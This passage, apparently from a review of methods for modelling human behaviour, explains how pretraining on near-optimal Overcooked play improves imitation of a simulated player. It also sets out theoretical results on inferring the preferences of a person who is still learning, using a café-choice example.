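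Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, use near-optimal play as a starting point for learning from people's behaviour. They first trained a neural network to play Overcooked well with copies of itself in a huge variety of kitchens, then trained the same network further to imitate human play. They reason that most people are closer to optimal than to random, so a network that already plays well can use the scarce human data to learn how people fall short.

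The "human" data came from a simulated player, which Yang and colleagues had designed partly by fitting it to real people. It played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and they used half of these games for training. A network that started from random settings imitated the player so poorly that it never delivered a soup in any of five test kitchens. A network that started from near-optimal play did deliver soups, and its scores were much closer to the simulated player's.

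Yet the two imitators predicted individual actions about equally well. The simulated player, like real ones, spent more than half of its time waiting, so the network that started from random settings could be accurate by predicting that it would wait. Prediction accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has captured how someone plays. A similar score isn't enough either, because two players can earn the same score in very different ways.

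Computer partners trained with the improved imitators also cooperated best with the simulated player in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes by a small margin. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these results still need to be confirmed with real people. In Laidlaw and Dragan's tests on real players, near-optimal play was a poor prediction by itself, so its value as a starting point would depend on how quickly human data could correct it.

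### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that something about the person stays the same from one task or moment to the next. Reddy and colleagues assume this of the person's beliefs, and methods that learn a planner assume it of the way the person plans. Laidlaw and Dragan let the observer's opinion of the person change, but assume that the person's policy does not. Practice can make such assumptions false. Reddy and colleagues expected their participants to get better at the game, so they included a practice period and varied the order of the two conditions. The participants also thought that they had improved, at least in the rounds with help.

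*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) drops the assumption that the policy is fixed. It considers someone who doesn't know their own reward at first, such as a viewer finding out which films they enjoy. The viewer experiences the rewards, but an observer, such as a recommendation system, sees only the choices. The process lasts T steps, without discounting.

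In one version, we know only that the person learns to do well. Their total reward over T steps falls short of the best policy's by at most f(T), and f(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. If there is only one state, the observer can find a good action by copying the person's previous choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is then at most 1 + f(T), because the observer is only one step behind the person.

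But, as with an optimal person, the observer can't learn how strong the preferences are. Someone who orders tea every evening may like only tea, or may like tea and coffee equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any method of estimating the reward has an error that in some cases never shrinks.

Noisy choices again reveal more. In the other version, the person makes softmax choices based on their current estimate of the reward, which becomes accurate over time. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each action and takes the logarithms of these counts, as if the policy had never changed. Early mistakes distort the result less over time.

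For example, suppose one café is worth 1 more than another and σ = 1. For the first 50 evenings, the person thinks the cafés are equally good and chooses at random. After that, the person knows the true difference and chooses the better café 73% of the time. The observer's average estimate of the difference would be 0.47 after 100 evenings, 0.89 after 500 and 0.99 after 5,000. An observer who knew when the learning had ended could reach an accurate estimate sooner by ignoring the first 50 evenings.

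Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T if the person's average error does too. The guarantee is weak if the person rarely chooses some of the actions. When there are several states, the observer learns differences between action values instead of the reward itself, so the observer still can't distinguish between rewards that fit the same policy. The results are purely theoretical, and some cases remain conjectures.

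The theory also assumes that the person's true reward never changes while they learn about it. Someone who starts to prefer one café after 50 evenings may have discovered what they liked all along, or may have acquired a taste for it. Their choices could be the same in both cases. The observer would have some reason to suspect an acquired taste if the person had been to both cafés many times before the change, since by then they presumably knew what each was like.
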